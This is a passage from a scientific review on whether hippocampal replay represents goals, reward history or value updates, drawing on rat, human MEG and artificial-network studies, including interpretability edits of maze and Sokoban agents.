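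Reward history explains much of what is replayed. In the eight-arm maze, the current goal became consistently more prominent in replay only after at least five rewards. In Pfeiffer's trial-by-trial reanalysis of the open field, Home emerged in smooth replay at about the seventh trial, when the rat had received about seven rewards there. In both tasks, the rats were heading for the goal before replay favoured it. Gillespie and colleagues argue that replay favours a site like Home because the rat has been rewarded there many times, and the similar timing in the two tasks supports this.

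The open-field sessions had no earlier goal, so the closest equivalent was the previous day's Home well. If old goals persist in replay overnight, that well should have had extra replay endpoints on the second day. Pfeiffer and Foster's outlier test showed that the new Home well stood out from the rest, but it does not rule out a smaller surplus at the old one. Counting the endpoints there in the existing data would be a simple check.

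The rat's location during replay seems less important. Gillespie and colleagues repeated their analysis for replays that occurred in the outer arms, almost all while the rat was drinking at the current goal, and again found that the previous goal was over-represented. How they selected events doesn't obviously explain the conflict either. The results were similar when they detected events from bursts of spiking, used only replays that ran outwards from the box, or used only the last replay before each choice. But they didn't measure where paths ended, so they would have missed a goal signal that affected only the endpoint within an arm.

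Pfeiffer and Foster also found that replays in the open field matched the rat's next path better than its previous one. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that this could happen because replay avoids the previous path, without any preference for the next one. The cluster at Home is harder to explain this way. When a rat had just found a Random well, it had usually drunk at Home just before, so suppression of recently visited places should have made Home less common in replay. Home's many rewards, or a goal signal, would have had to outweigh that suppression.

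Differences between the tasks explain the results least well when replay before trips to the goal is compared with replay before trips elsewhere. In the open field, replay of Home differed depending on whether the rat went there next, although accumulated reward was much the same in both cases. In the eight-arm maze, replay of the goal did not fall before the rat went elsewhere. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that the open-field comparison combined early and late trials, which could by itself produce such a difference. Gillespie and colleagues separated trials before and after the fifth reward and still found no drop before errors. They make a similar argument about a radial-maze experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which replay favoured the next arm on correct trials but not before errors. Most of those errors seem to have come early, before the day's reward sites had become predictable.

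However, an error in the eight-arm maze differs from leaving for a Random well. A rat that makes an error may have had the right goal until it got distracted at the last moment. Remote replay of all kinds was more frequent before errors, which Gillespie and colleagues think may reflect uncertainty or disengagement. A rat that sets off to search the open field has a good reason not to go to Home. The two comparisons could therefore differ because only the open-field one reliably captured a change of goal.

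Another possibility is that replay represents a goal only when the animal needs to work out a new route to it. A rat in the open field had to reach Home from a new starting point on almost every trial. In the eight-arm maze, the two central ports were 7.5 cm apart and the arms never moved, so a rat that remembered the right arm had little left to work out. None of these experiments varied the need for a new route while keeping reward history constant.

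Reward history therefore explains the average preference for Home reasonably well, but it doesn't explain why that preference depended on where the rat went next. The same kind of regression on the open-field recordings could include the number of rewards at each well, the time since the last visit and the rat's next destination. This would test whether the destination still had an effect after accounting for the other two.

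### Before a choice and after feedback

The content of replay might also change from moment to moment. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, looked for this in 24 people using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Participants chose between paths of three pictures. Each path ended in a reward of 0 to 9 points that drifted over the session. There were two "worlds" with two paths each, and the computer switched between worlds unpredictably.

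In each world, two different pairs of starting shapes led to the same two paths. If a trial began with a different pair from last time, participants had to use their knowledge of the world's structure to apply what they had just learned about the rewards. Wimmer and colleagues trained a decoder to recognize the brain's response to each of the 12 pictures, then tested whether traces of the pictures appeared in order while participants were deciding or resting.

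Wimmer and colleagues found that participants replayed the pictures in forward order before a choice, about 70 milliseconds apart. This replay was stronger when the starting pair had changed (p = 0.0004), which is when planning was most useful. After the points appeared, participants replayed the pictures in backward order, about 40 milliseconds apart. Backward replay of the world that wasn't on the screen was stronger the less often that world had come up recently (p = 0.014). Participants appeared to rehearse possible routes before choosing, and afterwards to rehearse routes they hadn't used much recently.

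Wimmer and colleagues point out that earlier rat studies did not separate little recent experience from low value, since rats seldom visit an arm they don't want. In their task, how often a world appeared didn't depend on its rewards, yet they still found the effect. This supports Gillespie and colleagues' claim that replay favours neglected places, though in a different species and with a much less direct measure of replay.

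In the eight-arm maze, many ripples before the choice occurred while the rat was drinking the small rewards in the box. Replays during these ripples came just after a reward as well as before a choice, so they may have had more in common with the human sequences after feedback than with those before a decision. The same could be true of many open-field replays, because rats also paused to drink at Random wells before returning to Home. Simply dividing replays into planning before a choice and memory after a reward therefore doesn't resolve the conflict between the two rat experiments.

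The sequences found in humans before a choice are not evidence of a represented goal either, because they strengthened similarly for the path the participant went on to choose and the one they rejected. MEG also can't record individual place cells, and the analysis averaged sequence strength over several seconds. This method can show that people reactivated a path in order, but not that a particular reactivation stopped at the reward they wanted.

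## Could paths end at rewards because replay updates estimates of value?

A rat that has just found food at the end of a corridor knows that its last step was rewarded, but it may not yet have learned that the corridor is worth entering. On the value-updating account, the rat learns this through replay when it pauses, and replayed paths often include reward sites because a new or changed reward affects the estimated value of the choices that lead there.

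### Gain and need

Mattar and Daw (2018), in *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay*, turned this idea into a rule for choosing what to replay. Replaying a remembered step recomputes its stored value Q(s, a), the future reward that their simulated animal expects from taking action *a* at place *s*:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × (highest Q at s′)

Here *r* is the reward that came with the step, and s′ is the place the step led to. The discount factor γ, which was 0.9 in the simulations, makes later rewards count for less. The animal replays whichever step has the highest priority:

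Priority = Gain(s, a) × Need(s)

Gain(s, a) = Σ [P′(b) − P(b)] × Q′(s, b)

Need(s) = Σ γⁱ × (chance of being at s after i steps)

In the gain formula, the sum covers every action *b* available at the place. P(b) is the chance of choosing that action before the update, P′(b) is the chance afterwards, and Q′ is the updated value. Gain is the extra reward the animal expects on each visit because the update has changed what it does there. Learning that a place is better than expected produces no gain unless it changes the animal's choices. Need is the expected number of future visits, with sooner visits counting for more.

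Suppose a corridor has four places, A, B, C and D, with food just beyond D. A rat can go forward or back, and as in Mattar and Daw's simulations, the chance of each action is proportional to e^(5Q), where Q is the action's estimated value. All values start at zero, so the rat chooses each direction half the time. It then steps from D to the food and receives a reward of 1, so the value of going forward from D becomes 1.

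At this point, only the step from C to D is worth replaying. Replaying it raises its value to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and raises the chance of going forward from C from 50 to 98.9 per cent, so the gain is 0.9 × (0.989 − 0.5) = 0.44. Replaying the step from B to C would change nothing yet, because the values at C are still zero. Once C has been updated, the step from B becomes worth replaying, and then the step from A.

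| Replayed step | New value | Chance of going forward afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to D | 0.90 | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| B to C | 0.81 | 98.3% | 0.39 |
| A to B | 0.73 | 97.5% | 0.35 |

The replay runs backwards from the food, although the rule does not favour that direction. Replaying the same steps again would have no gain, because it would not change the values.

The need term keeps the replay on one path. Suppose a side passage also leads to D, but the rat hardly ever enters it. Replaying the step from the passage to D has a gain of 0.44, the same as replaying the step from C to D. If the need is 1 for each place in the corridor and 0.1 for the passage, the passage has a priority of only 0.044. After updating C, the replay therefore continues to B, which has a priority of 0.39, instead of branching into the passage. Mattar and Daw found that their simulations produced replay along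 single paths only when priority included need.

### Paths towards the reward

The corridor replay starts beside the food and ends at the entrance. The model explains paths that do end at rewards as forward replays, which it produces mainly before a run, when need is highest for the places just ahead. A forward replay can grow one step at a time, and each added step updates the values of all the actions before it. It can grow only along the action with the highest current value. Those actions lead to the reward, so the replay does too.

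No variable in the model represents a target, but the values together can guide an animal to the reward from every place. A represented goal could switch from one well to another in a single step, whereas an animal relying on stored values would have to recompute them place by place or keep a separate set for each destination.

Mattar and Daw also simulated a field of 54 squares with some walls, a fixed reward and random starting places. Updates clustered near the reward, even in forward replay alone. But they counted where updates happened, not where sequences ended, so the simulation doesn't reproduce the cluster of endpoints at the Home well. The last turn before the reward received more updates than squares closer to the reward, because a wrong choice at the turn matters more. If gain determines what is replayed, replay should concentrate on places where the animal could easily go wrong,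 which needn't include the reward site.

### Larger rewards and reverse replay

The best-known evidence for the value-updating account comes from an experiment in which Ambrose and colleagues (2016) changed the size of the reward at one end of a track for five rats. As Pfeiffer describes, the number of reverse replays changed with the size of the reward, but the number of forward replays did not. Mattar and Daw's simulated animal showed a similar pattern when a reward was sometimes quadrupled or removed.

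The gain formula shows why good and bad news can have different effects. Suppose an animal usually takes an action worth 1 and then learns that its value has changed:

| New value of the usual action | Value of the alternative | Chance of the usual action, before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 99.3%, then almost 100% | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0 | 99.3%, then 50% | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 92.4%, then 7.6% | 0.42 |

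A larger reward makes the animal only slightly more reliable in choosing the action that leads to it. Learning that the reward is gone produces a large gain if the animal has a good alternative, but none if it has nothing better to do. Rats on a track have no other source of reward, which could explain why removing the reward reduced reverse replay. If they had a good alternative, removing the reward should increase reverse replay. Testing this would be better than varying reward size, because Zhou and colleagues' context model, in which reward simply strengthens memory, also reproduces the effect of reward size on backward replay.

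Kleinman and Foster (2025), in *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling*, repeated the basic experiment while using a drug to reduce the activity of dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region involved in reward. Rats ran between two wells that each gave 0.1 ml of liquid chocolate, until one well began to give 0.4 ml. On familiar tracks without the drug, reverse replay at the larger reward rose from 0.0033 to 0.0128 events per second. The latter rate is about one event for every 78 seconds of waiting. Reverse replay rose by a similar amount with the drug.

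On new tracks, silencing the neurons stopped reverse replay from shifting towards the end with the larger reward, because replay tended to increase at both ends. So dopamine neurons in this region seem to help direct reverse replay to the better site while an environment is new. Kleinman and Foster suggest that another source of dopamine, the locus coeruleus, may compensate once the track is familiar. The new-track results come from eight drug sessions in three rats, and the drug probably reduced the neurons' activity without eliminating it.

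A second experiment varied the reward at one end unpredictably from lap to lap, between nothing and 0.8 ml. Ripples were more frequent when the reward was large, but for a given reward they were slightly less frequent if the previous one had been larger. This fits a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the one it expected, which determines how much its stored values have to change. If each reward simply added strength to a site, a larger previous reward would have made ripples more frequent. But the effect was tiny, explaining about 1 per cent of the remaining variation in ripple rate in the rats with silenced neurons, and the analysis didn't separate ripples by what they replayed.

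All these reverse replays do little to explain why paths end at rewards, because they began where the rat was drinking and ran towards the other end of the track. A larger reward therefore produced more paths leading away from it. Forward replays from the other end would have led towards the larger reward, but Kleinman and Foster found no consistent change in the rate of forward replays, or of replays that began far from the rat. This isn't strong evidence against goal coding, since a rat on a track heads for the other end next whatever the size of the reward. But it means the effects of reward size support the value-updating account mainly as an explanation of where replay starts.

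### From reverse replay to a biased map

Reverse replay could still cause later paths to end at the reward. *Recurrent network model for learning goal-directed sequences through reverse replay* describes a network in which short-term changes at the synapses cause a firing sequence to strengthen the links running in the opposite direction. Reverse replay from a reward therefore strengthens the links that lead forward to it, and later replay tends to follow those links.

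If the brain works this way, value updating would determine where replay begins, and biased sampling would determine where later replay ends. Interrupting only the reverse replays that begin at a reward should then make forward replays to that reward rarer. If a represented goal attracts replay instead, it would still do so after the interruption, unless the goal signal also depended on those reverse replays.

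Bhattarai, Lee and Jung (2020), in *Distinct effects of reward and navigation history*, examined forward and reverse replay on a maze with four routes to the same water port. The rat turned left or right twice on each lap, and only one of the four combinations earned water in a given block of trials. In three rats, the rate of reverse replay at the port was higher after correct trials than after errors. The rate of forward replay didn't differ significantly, but forward replays matched the routes more closely after correct trials. Both effects also appeared for routes the rat had not just taken.

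This fits the idea that a reward triggers updates along every route that could lead to it. But the number of reverse replays per ripple wasn't significantly higher after correct trials, so the higher rate may mostly reflect more frequent ripples. The comparisons for forward replay included only 36 replays of the current route after errors and 34 of the other routes. Gain and need also predict which steps an animal will replay, not how closely a replay will match a route.

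The experiment also compared the routes that the rat would need in later blocks with those it had already used that session. Need should favour the later routes, but there were about as many forward replays of each (259 and 271), though the later routes matched slightly better (p = 0.049). The used routes would be needed again in the day's second session, so the difference in need may have been small. And because the maze was a loop, a forward replay of a whole lap would begin and end at the port where the rat was already sitting, so its endpoint would reveal little about where the rat wants to go.

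### Sleep after a reward changes

Sleep replay lets researchers study changing values when the animal isn't travelling. Tong, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays*, trained rats on a T-maze that gave four seconds of sugar water on each side. They cut one side to two seconds for five days, then raised it to eight. The rats first lost their preference for the four-second side, then came to prefer the eight-second side.

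In the six rats with recordings, sleep replay had already shifted towards the newly larger reward on the last day before a rat showed a clear preference for it. Replay while the rats rested awake in a separate box didn't shift significantly, even after they had changed their choices. The sleep result fits the idea that replay updates stored values before behaviour has fully adjusted. But the rats had drunk the new rewards earlier that day and had already lost their old preference. A stronger memory of the larger reward would produce the same shift.

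The earlier cut from four seconds to two could separate these explanations. If four seconds of sugar water is worth 1, both sides start with that value, and the rat is equally likely to choose either. Learning that one side is now worth 0.5 gains the rat 0.21, because it then chooses the better side more often. The rat has nothing new to learn about the other side. The value-updating account therefore predicts that replay on the first night will favour the side that got worse, while an account based on memory strength predicts more replay of the larger reward. Tong and colleagues concentrated their analysis on the last day of the smaller reward and the days around the later reversal.

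### Replay when the animal is uncertain

Mattar and Daw's simulated animal has complete knowledge of its environment. In *Exploring replay*, Antonov and Dayan extend gain and need to an animal that is unsure about its environment. Their model combines places with the animal's beliefs, so an update can include the value of finding something out.

For example, suppose a rat has two visits left and knows that one well gives a reward 51 per cent of the time. The other well's rate is unknown, with every value from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. Two visits to the known well yield 1.02 rewards on average. A first visit to the unknown well yields 0.5 on average. If the rat finds a reward there, the well's estimated rate rises to two-thirds and the rat should return. Otherwise, it should switch to the known well. The expected total is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.667) + (0.5 × 0.51) = 1.09, so trying the unknown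 well first is better even though its estimated rate starts slightly lower.

Antonov and Dayan also simulated a maze in which a barrier might block a shorter route. An animal that was certain of its map kept taking the longer route for 2,000 moves after the barrier had gone, and its replay reinforced the habit. An animal that thought the barrier might be open replayed a path from the barrier back to its position. This replay updated its value estimates, which led it to investigate.

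The path in this simulation begins at a place that has never held a reward and ends at the animal. A sampler biased only by reward and familiarity would not favour such a path. The barrier could count as a temporary goal, since the animal then goes there, but if the goal determined the endpoint, the path should end at the barrier. Recording the direction of replay before a rat first investigates a possible shortcut would help to distinguish between the accounts.

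The theory also covers uncertainty about where a reward will be. If a rat expects milk at one of two wells, it may need the routes to both, and the more likely well should have the higher need. The rat could therefore have a goal even if its replay goes to two wells, because it may be preparing for two possible goals.

When the barrier turned out to be closed and the same model evaluated each step of replay separately, replay corrected the values near the barrier but left those further back too high. The animal was therefore still drawn towards the barrier. Antonov and Dayan solved this by having the model evaluate a whole sequence by its total benefit. In this version of the theory, a disappointment should trigger replay of the entire route to the disappointing place.

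### Where the accounts disagree

Moving a reward is only one way to separate the accounts. They also make different predictions in these situations:

| Situation | Goal coding | Biased sampling | Value updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal has learned the values and still travels to the reward site | Endpoints stay at the goal | Endpoints stay at the reward | Replay of the site becomes less frequent |
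| A reward shrinks and a better one is available | Endpoints move to the better site | Endpoints move slowly | Replay of the disappointing site increases for a time |
| A signal selects one of two equally rewarded wells | Endpoints follow the signal | Both wells remain equally likely | Replay may follow the signal through need, but weakens once the animal has learned what to do |

The open-field recordings seem to conflict with what the value-updating account predicts once values are learned. Home became prominent in smooth replay only after the rats' routes had stopped improving, and it stayed prominent. If replay were mainly updating values to improve the rats' choices, Home should have been prominent earlier and then become less so.

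Mattar and Daw's model can reduce this conflict. In their simulations, orderly replay became rarer with experience, but each replay was more likely to include places the animal regularly visited, because need became concentrated on its usual route. Home's share of replay could therefore rise while the number of replays reaching it fell. Counting the replays that ended at Home per minute of pausing would test this, since value updating predicts a decline and goal coding doesn't.

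### Can gain and need fit anything?

Gain and need depend on things experimenters can't observe directly, such as the animal's current value estimates, the alternatives it considers and where it expects to go. With enough freedom to choose these, a modeller could explain almost any endpoint, for example by attributing a replay towards a reward to high need and a replay towards an unwanted place to high gain.

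The prediction that replay weakens after learning depends on what the modeller assumes keeps replay going. Mattar and Daw gave every step a minimum gain of 10⁻¹⁰, so their simulated animal always used all 20 replay steps allowed at the start and end of a trial. Once the animal had nothing left to learn, need alone determined the order of the steps, and replay kept to places the animal was likely to visit, much as it might if replay represented a goal. Antonov and Dayan instead stopped replay when its expected benefit fell below a threshold, but in their maze simulations they made the stored values fade so that there was always something to relearn.

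Forgetting can also reverse which choices are worth replaying. Antonov, Gagne and colleagues (*Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay*, 2022) modelled an experiment in which people moved between pictures worth different numbers of points and tended to replay their bad choices. In the model, people keep relearning the value of good choices by making them, but forget how bad the others are. Replaying a bad choice can then have more gain than replaying a good one. The same mechanism might explain why rats replay arms they don't currently want, but it means gain can favour either the better or the worse option.

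One reply to this objection is that Mattar and Daw reproduced many findings without fitting parameters to the replay data. But they matched the general pattern of the findings, not their size. They also acknowledge that their calculation of gain is unrealistic, because the animal would have to know the result of an update before making it. They present the rule as a description of which replays would be most useful, not of how the brain finds them.

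A better reply is that researchers can estimate the hidden quantities from behaviour. Antonov and colleagues fitted forgetting and the threshold for replay to each person's choices, then examined what the fitted model replayed. The theory also rules out some replays. Unless a modeller adds a minimum gain, it gives no priority to updates that can't improve any choice or to places the animal will never revisit. In the open-field task, a modeller could estimate values and forgetting from the rats' routes, fix the minimum gain or the threshold in advance, and predict where replay should end on trials left out of the fit. Comparing these predictions with those of a sampling model fitted to the same routes would show whether gain and need predict the endpoints better than familiarity does.

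## Can artificial networks separate a goal signal from a distorted map?

In a rat, the current goal, reward history and connection strengths tend to change together, and experimenters can observe only some of them. With an artificial neural network, a researcher knows exactly what earned reward during training and can inspect every connection. The researcher can also move the target after training, when the connections no longer change, or edit one internal feature and leave the rest unchanged.

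### Uneven experience without uneven fields

In *Sufficient conditions for offline reactivation in recurrent neural networks*, Krishna, Bredenberg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to track a simulated animal's position. In a recurrent network, activity at each moment feeds into the next. The networks received only the animal's velocity and had to output the activity of simulated place cells, while random noise disturbed the networks at every step. The task had no reward or goal.

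After training, Krishna and colleagues cut off the velocity input, doubled the variance of the noise, and decoded position from the most active place cells. The activity still traced smooth paths through the arena. According to their theory, this happens because a network that tracks position well in spite of noise has learned to correct its errors, and the best correction moves the activity towards states that were common in training. Without input, each small change in activity is

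Δr = σ² × ∇log p(r) × Δt + √2 × σ × noise

Here *r* is the network's activity, Δt is the length of the step, σ is the strength of the noise during training, and p(r) measures how common a state was in training. The term ∇log p(r) points towards more common states, so the first part of the formula moves the activity towards them. The second part adds random noise. In the long run, this procedure, called Langevin sampling, should make the network visit each state about as often as it did in training.

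To test the theory, Krishna and colleagues trained other networks on the movements of an animal that kept to a ring of places around the middle of the arena. When noise alone drove these networks, the decoded paths gathered on the same ring. The simulated place fields were scattered evenly and only the animal's movements had changed, so the bias must have come from what the networks learned, not from extra fields. This shows that an even set of place fields, like the one Pfeiffer and Foster reported, doesn't rule out biased sampling.

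The formula also implies that weaker noise exaggerates the bias. If the noise isn't doubled, the activity settles into a distribution proportional to p² instead of p. If an animal spends 10 per cent of its time at one well and divides the rest equally among 35 others, the favoured well would account for 10 per cent of the sampled positions with doubled noise and 30 per cent without the doubling. In the simulations, the paths gathered on the ring at both noise levels.

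These networks point to a bias, learned from experience, towards places where the animal spent its time. In the open field, however, time spent at a well explained little about how strongly replay represented it. The theory also predicts how often each place should appear, but not where a path should stop.

Journeys with a regular destination are a closer match to the Home-well task. Casco-Rodriguez, Krishna and Baraniuk (2026), in *Leakage and Second-Order Dynamics Improve Hippocampal RNN Replay*, dropped the assumption that the animal's chance of being at each place stays constant over time. They worked out what an ideal network would learn from noisy journeys that start at 0 and drift towards a destination μ. At time *t*, its error correction pulls the activity towards

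μ × (1 − e^(−θt))

where θ sets how quickly the journeys approach the destination. If the destination is 100 cm away and θ is 1 per second, the pull is centred on 63 cm after one second and 95 cm after three. An internally generated path would therefore head for the usual destination and stay near it.

Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues link this pattern to intention because the training journeys are directed toward a destination. But the network has learned only the statistics of those journeys. It has no separate variable for the destination that a researcher could change. So if the destination moved, the network's activity without input should keep heading for the old one until the network is retrained.

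In *Second-Order Dynamics in Noisy RNNs Produce Exploration and Temporal Compression in Replay*, Casco-Rodriguez, Krishna and Baraniuk (2026) studied what changes the speed and range of such paths. Adding fatigue after training made the paths cover more of the environment but move more slowly. Adding momentum, which keeps activity moving in the same direction, made them faster. A change in fatigue or momentum could therefore change where a burst of fixed length ends, even with the same learned map and no goal.

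### Place fields that follow value

The networks in Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2025), *A Model of Place Field Reorganization During Reward Maximization*, learned from reward. A simulated agent ran along a track from a fixed start to a reward. Each of its place fields was a bump with an adjustable height, centre and width. One part of the network, the critic, estimated the value of the agent's position from the activity of the place cells, and another part, the actor, chose the next move. At every step, the network used the error in the value estimate to adjust both parts and, a hundred times more slowly, the place fields.

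Within the first few trials, the average activity of the place cells rose at the reward, although the agent was still spending most of its time near the start. Kumar and colleagues compared this with an agent whose fields learned to predict where it would go next. In that agent, the concentration of fields followed the time spent at each place throughout training, so the early concentration in the first agent must have come from reward. Later in training, the first agent also spent most of its time at the reward site, so a researcher who examined only the final map could have confused the effect of reward with the effect of time spent there.

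The crowding reflects value in a specific way. For small changes, Kumar and colleagues show that the parameter controlling a field's height grows by approximately

2 × (0.0001 / 0.01) × w² = 0.02w²

where *w* is the weight the critic gives that cell, and the two numbers in brackets are the learning rates for the fields and the critic. A cell with a weight of 3 changes nine times as much as a cell with a weight of 1. Because the weight is squared, a weight of −3 would have the same effect as a weight of 3. The task had only positive rewards, but the formula suggests that a place associated with bad outcomes could gain taller fields too. A tall field would then show that a place matters to the value estimate, not that the agent is trying to get there.

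Kumar and colleagues trained agents to find a reward at five locations in turn, with 50,000 trials before each move. All the agents learned the first two locations equally well, but those without random fluctuations in their place fields struggled with the last three, even though the fifth was the same as the first. If the network had contained a goal that could be set to a new place, returning to a familiar location should have been easy. The result shows a value estimate and the distortion it produces in the map, but no separate goal.

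Crowding also seems to have contributed little to the agent's success. Letting the fields' centres move didn't significantly improve performance, but letting their widths and heights change did. The crowding also shrank as the number of fields grew. *Flexible navigation with neuromodulated cognitive maps* likewise reports that, in a different navigation model, reward-driven changes to place cells had a weak effect and did not substantially improve behaviour. Crowding in animals may similarly be a by-product of learning about reward. Kumar and colleagues' main simulations don't include replay, so they don't show whether replay would end where the fields gather.

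### A reward location that is decodable but unused

The agents most relevant to the goal-coding account have an internal feature that marks a target, but finding such a feature isn't enough to show that it represents a goal. For example, a simple robot might move along a row of ten squares and always go to the right-hand end. Its camera detects a piece of cheese and its memory stores the cheese's position, but the connection from that memory to its wheels has a strength of zero. A decoder applied to the memory finds the cheese every time, even after someone moves it, but the robot still goes to the right-hand end. The robot encodes the cheese only as part of the scene.

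A trained network can behave in much the same way. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had learned to reach cheese in thousands of mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. After training, when the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, it reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time.

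Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the cheese. Each of these channels is a 16 × 16 grid of activity laid over the maze, with high activity where the cheese is. In one maze, they replaced the activity in the 11 channels with activity recorded when the cheese was far from the corner. The channels then marked that distant location, but the network did not head there. Anyone who decoded the channels and took the marked place to be the network's destination would have been wrong.

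In other cases, the same channels did influence where the network went. When Mini and colleagues copied in activity from mazes with the cheese in a different place, the network's most likely move at the point where the routes diverged changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the copied activity came from mazes with the cheese in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent. This control shows how often the swap changed the move for reasons other than the cheese's position.

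Setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value often made the network go to the part of the maze which that activation represented. None of the network's connections had changed, so a newly learned bias can't explain the new destination. This is good evidence of a target signal that affects behaviour.

However, the signal only partly controlled the destination. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also have carried information about the cheese. It was harder to redirect the network to places far from its usual route to the top-right corner. The network responded to both the corner, which resembles a past reward site, and the cheese, which resembles a current target. A rat's replay could depend on a similar mixture, in which a goal signal works best for places the learned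 map already favors.

### When an edit fails

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) gives a general reason to intervene, which is that decoding information from a network doesn't establish that the network uses it. According to the paper, a convincing edit should leave unrelated information intact, and its effect should differ from that of no edit, a random edit or an edit towards the wrong target. It should also change the whole sequence that follows, not just the immediate readout. For a replayed path, the activity itself would have to travel to a different endpoint.

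An edit with no effect can be misleading too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports tests of a language model that navigated a grid. The experimenters took activity from a version of the grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else and inserted it into one layer of the network at a time. The model's next move didn't change in any of 456 attempts. Inserting the activity into all the layers at once always changed it. The model was using the position information, but the information was spread across layers, so an experimenter who tried only one layer at a time could have concluded that the model wasn't using it. Similarly, if silencing one group of goal-related neurons in a rat had no effect on replay, replay might still depend on the goal.

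### Changing the route but not the target

In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid until each one sits on a target square. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game from reward. They trained simple decoders to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it.

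Other decoders, given only the picture of the board, did much worse. This comparison guards against the robot's problem. The target squares are visible on the board, so a decoder could find them in the network's activity even if the network never used them. Future moves aren't visible, so the network must have worked out something about them.

Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. Along the short route, they added activity patterns that decoded as "never", and they added another pattern for the first move of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

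| Edited route | Layer of the network | Success with decoder's patterns | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent's | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

For the agent's route, the success rate of random patterns had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points across five sets, so some sets must have worked quite often. The decoder's patterns were much more consistent, which makes a general disruption of the network an unlikely explanation.

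These edits changed the route and left the targets where they were. The result therefore identifies a representation of the path that influences behaviour, but not a representation of the goal. Similarly, replay that goes around a new barrier to the same well does not identify a representation of the goal.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, came closer to showing how a target can determine where a path ends. They examined a similar Sokoban network and found separate channels for the paths of boxes and for objects on the board, mainly the targets. The network's connections extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. On their own, these connections would extend the path past the target, but the picture of the board and the target channels both stop it by supplying negative input there.

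The goal-coding account needs this kind of mechanism, because a marked location sets the end of a path. But the network marks the target squares as features of the board. With several boxes and targets, a marker alone doesn't determine which box will go where.

Taufeeque and colleagues also erased the activity that channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing it in the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing it in 37 other channels, which included the target channels, lowered it by only 10.5 per cent. The network recomputed each erased channel from the current board, where the targets were still visible, so it could still locate them. The smaller drop therefore doesn't show that the target's location hardly matters. A direct test would move a target marker inside the network, keep the picture of the board the same and check whether the path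 stops at the new place.

### Limits of the comparison with rats

In the maze and in Sokoban, the network's input includes the target at every step, whereas a rat has to remember the Home well. Editing a feature that comes from a visible target shows how a target signal can work, but not where a remembered target would be stored.

The activity that researchers decoded in these agents also isn't replay, because it occurs while the network is receiving input and choosing moves. The position-tracking networks generate paths without input, but they have no reward or target. *Online Preplay and Offline Replay Optimize Action Selection* (2026) observes that existing models rarely combine spontaneous bursts, replay of places and an effect of that replay on action. It presents a model in which learning changes both the connections between place cells and those from place cells to actions. In such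 a model, a path that ends at a reward could still result from biased connections.

The simulations also can't show how fast a rat's map becomes biased. Home became prominent in the rats' replay within a single session, whereas Kumar and colleagues trained their agents for 50,000 trials per target, with learning rates they chose themselves. They also say that their learning method would need more realistic rules before it could describe a biological mechanism.

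Networks could still help by testing the methods that researchers use on rats. Suppose a network learned the Home-well task, stored the target separately from its connections and generated paths from noise. A researcher could switch the stored target from one well to another without changing the connections, or train the connections on one well and set the target to another. The researcher could then convert the network's activity into spikes and analyse them in the same way as the open-field recordings. Unlike with a rat, the researcher would know whether the target or the connections had caused the paths to end at Home, and could check whether the analysis identified the right cause. Yu and colleagues' model of theta sweeps might be a good starting point, because it already keeps the goal input separate from an even map.
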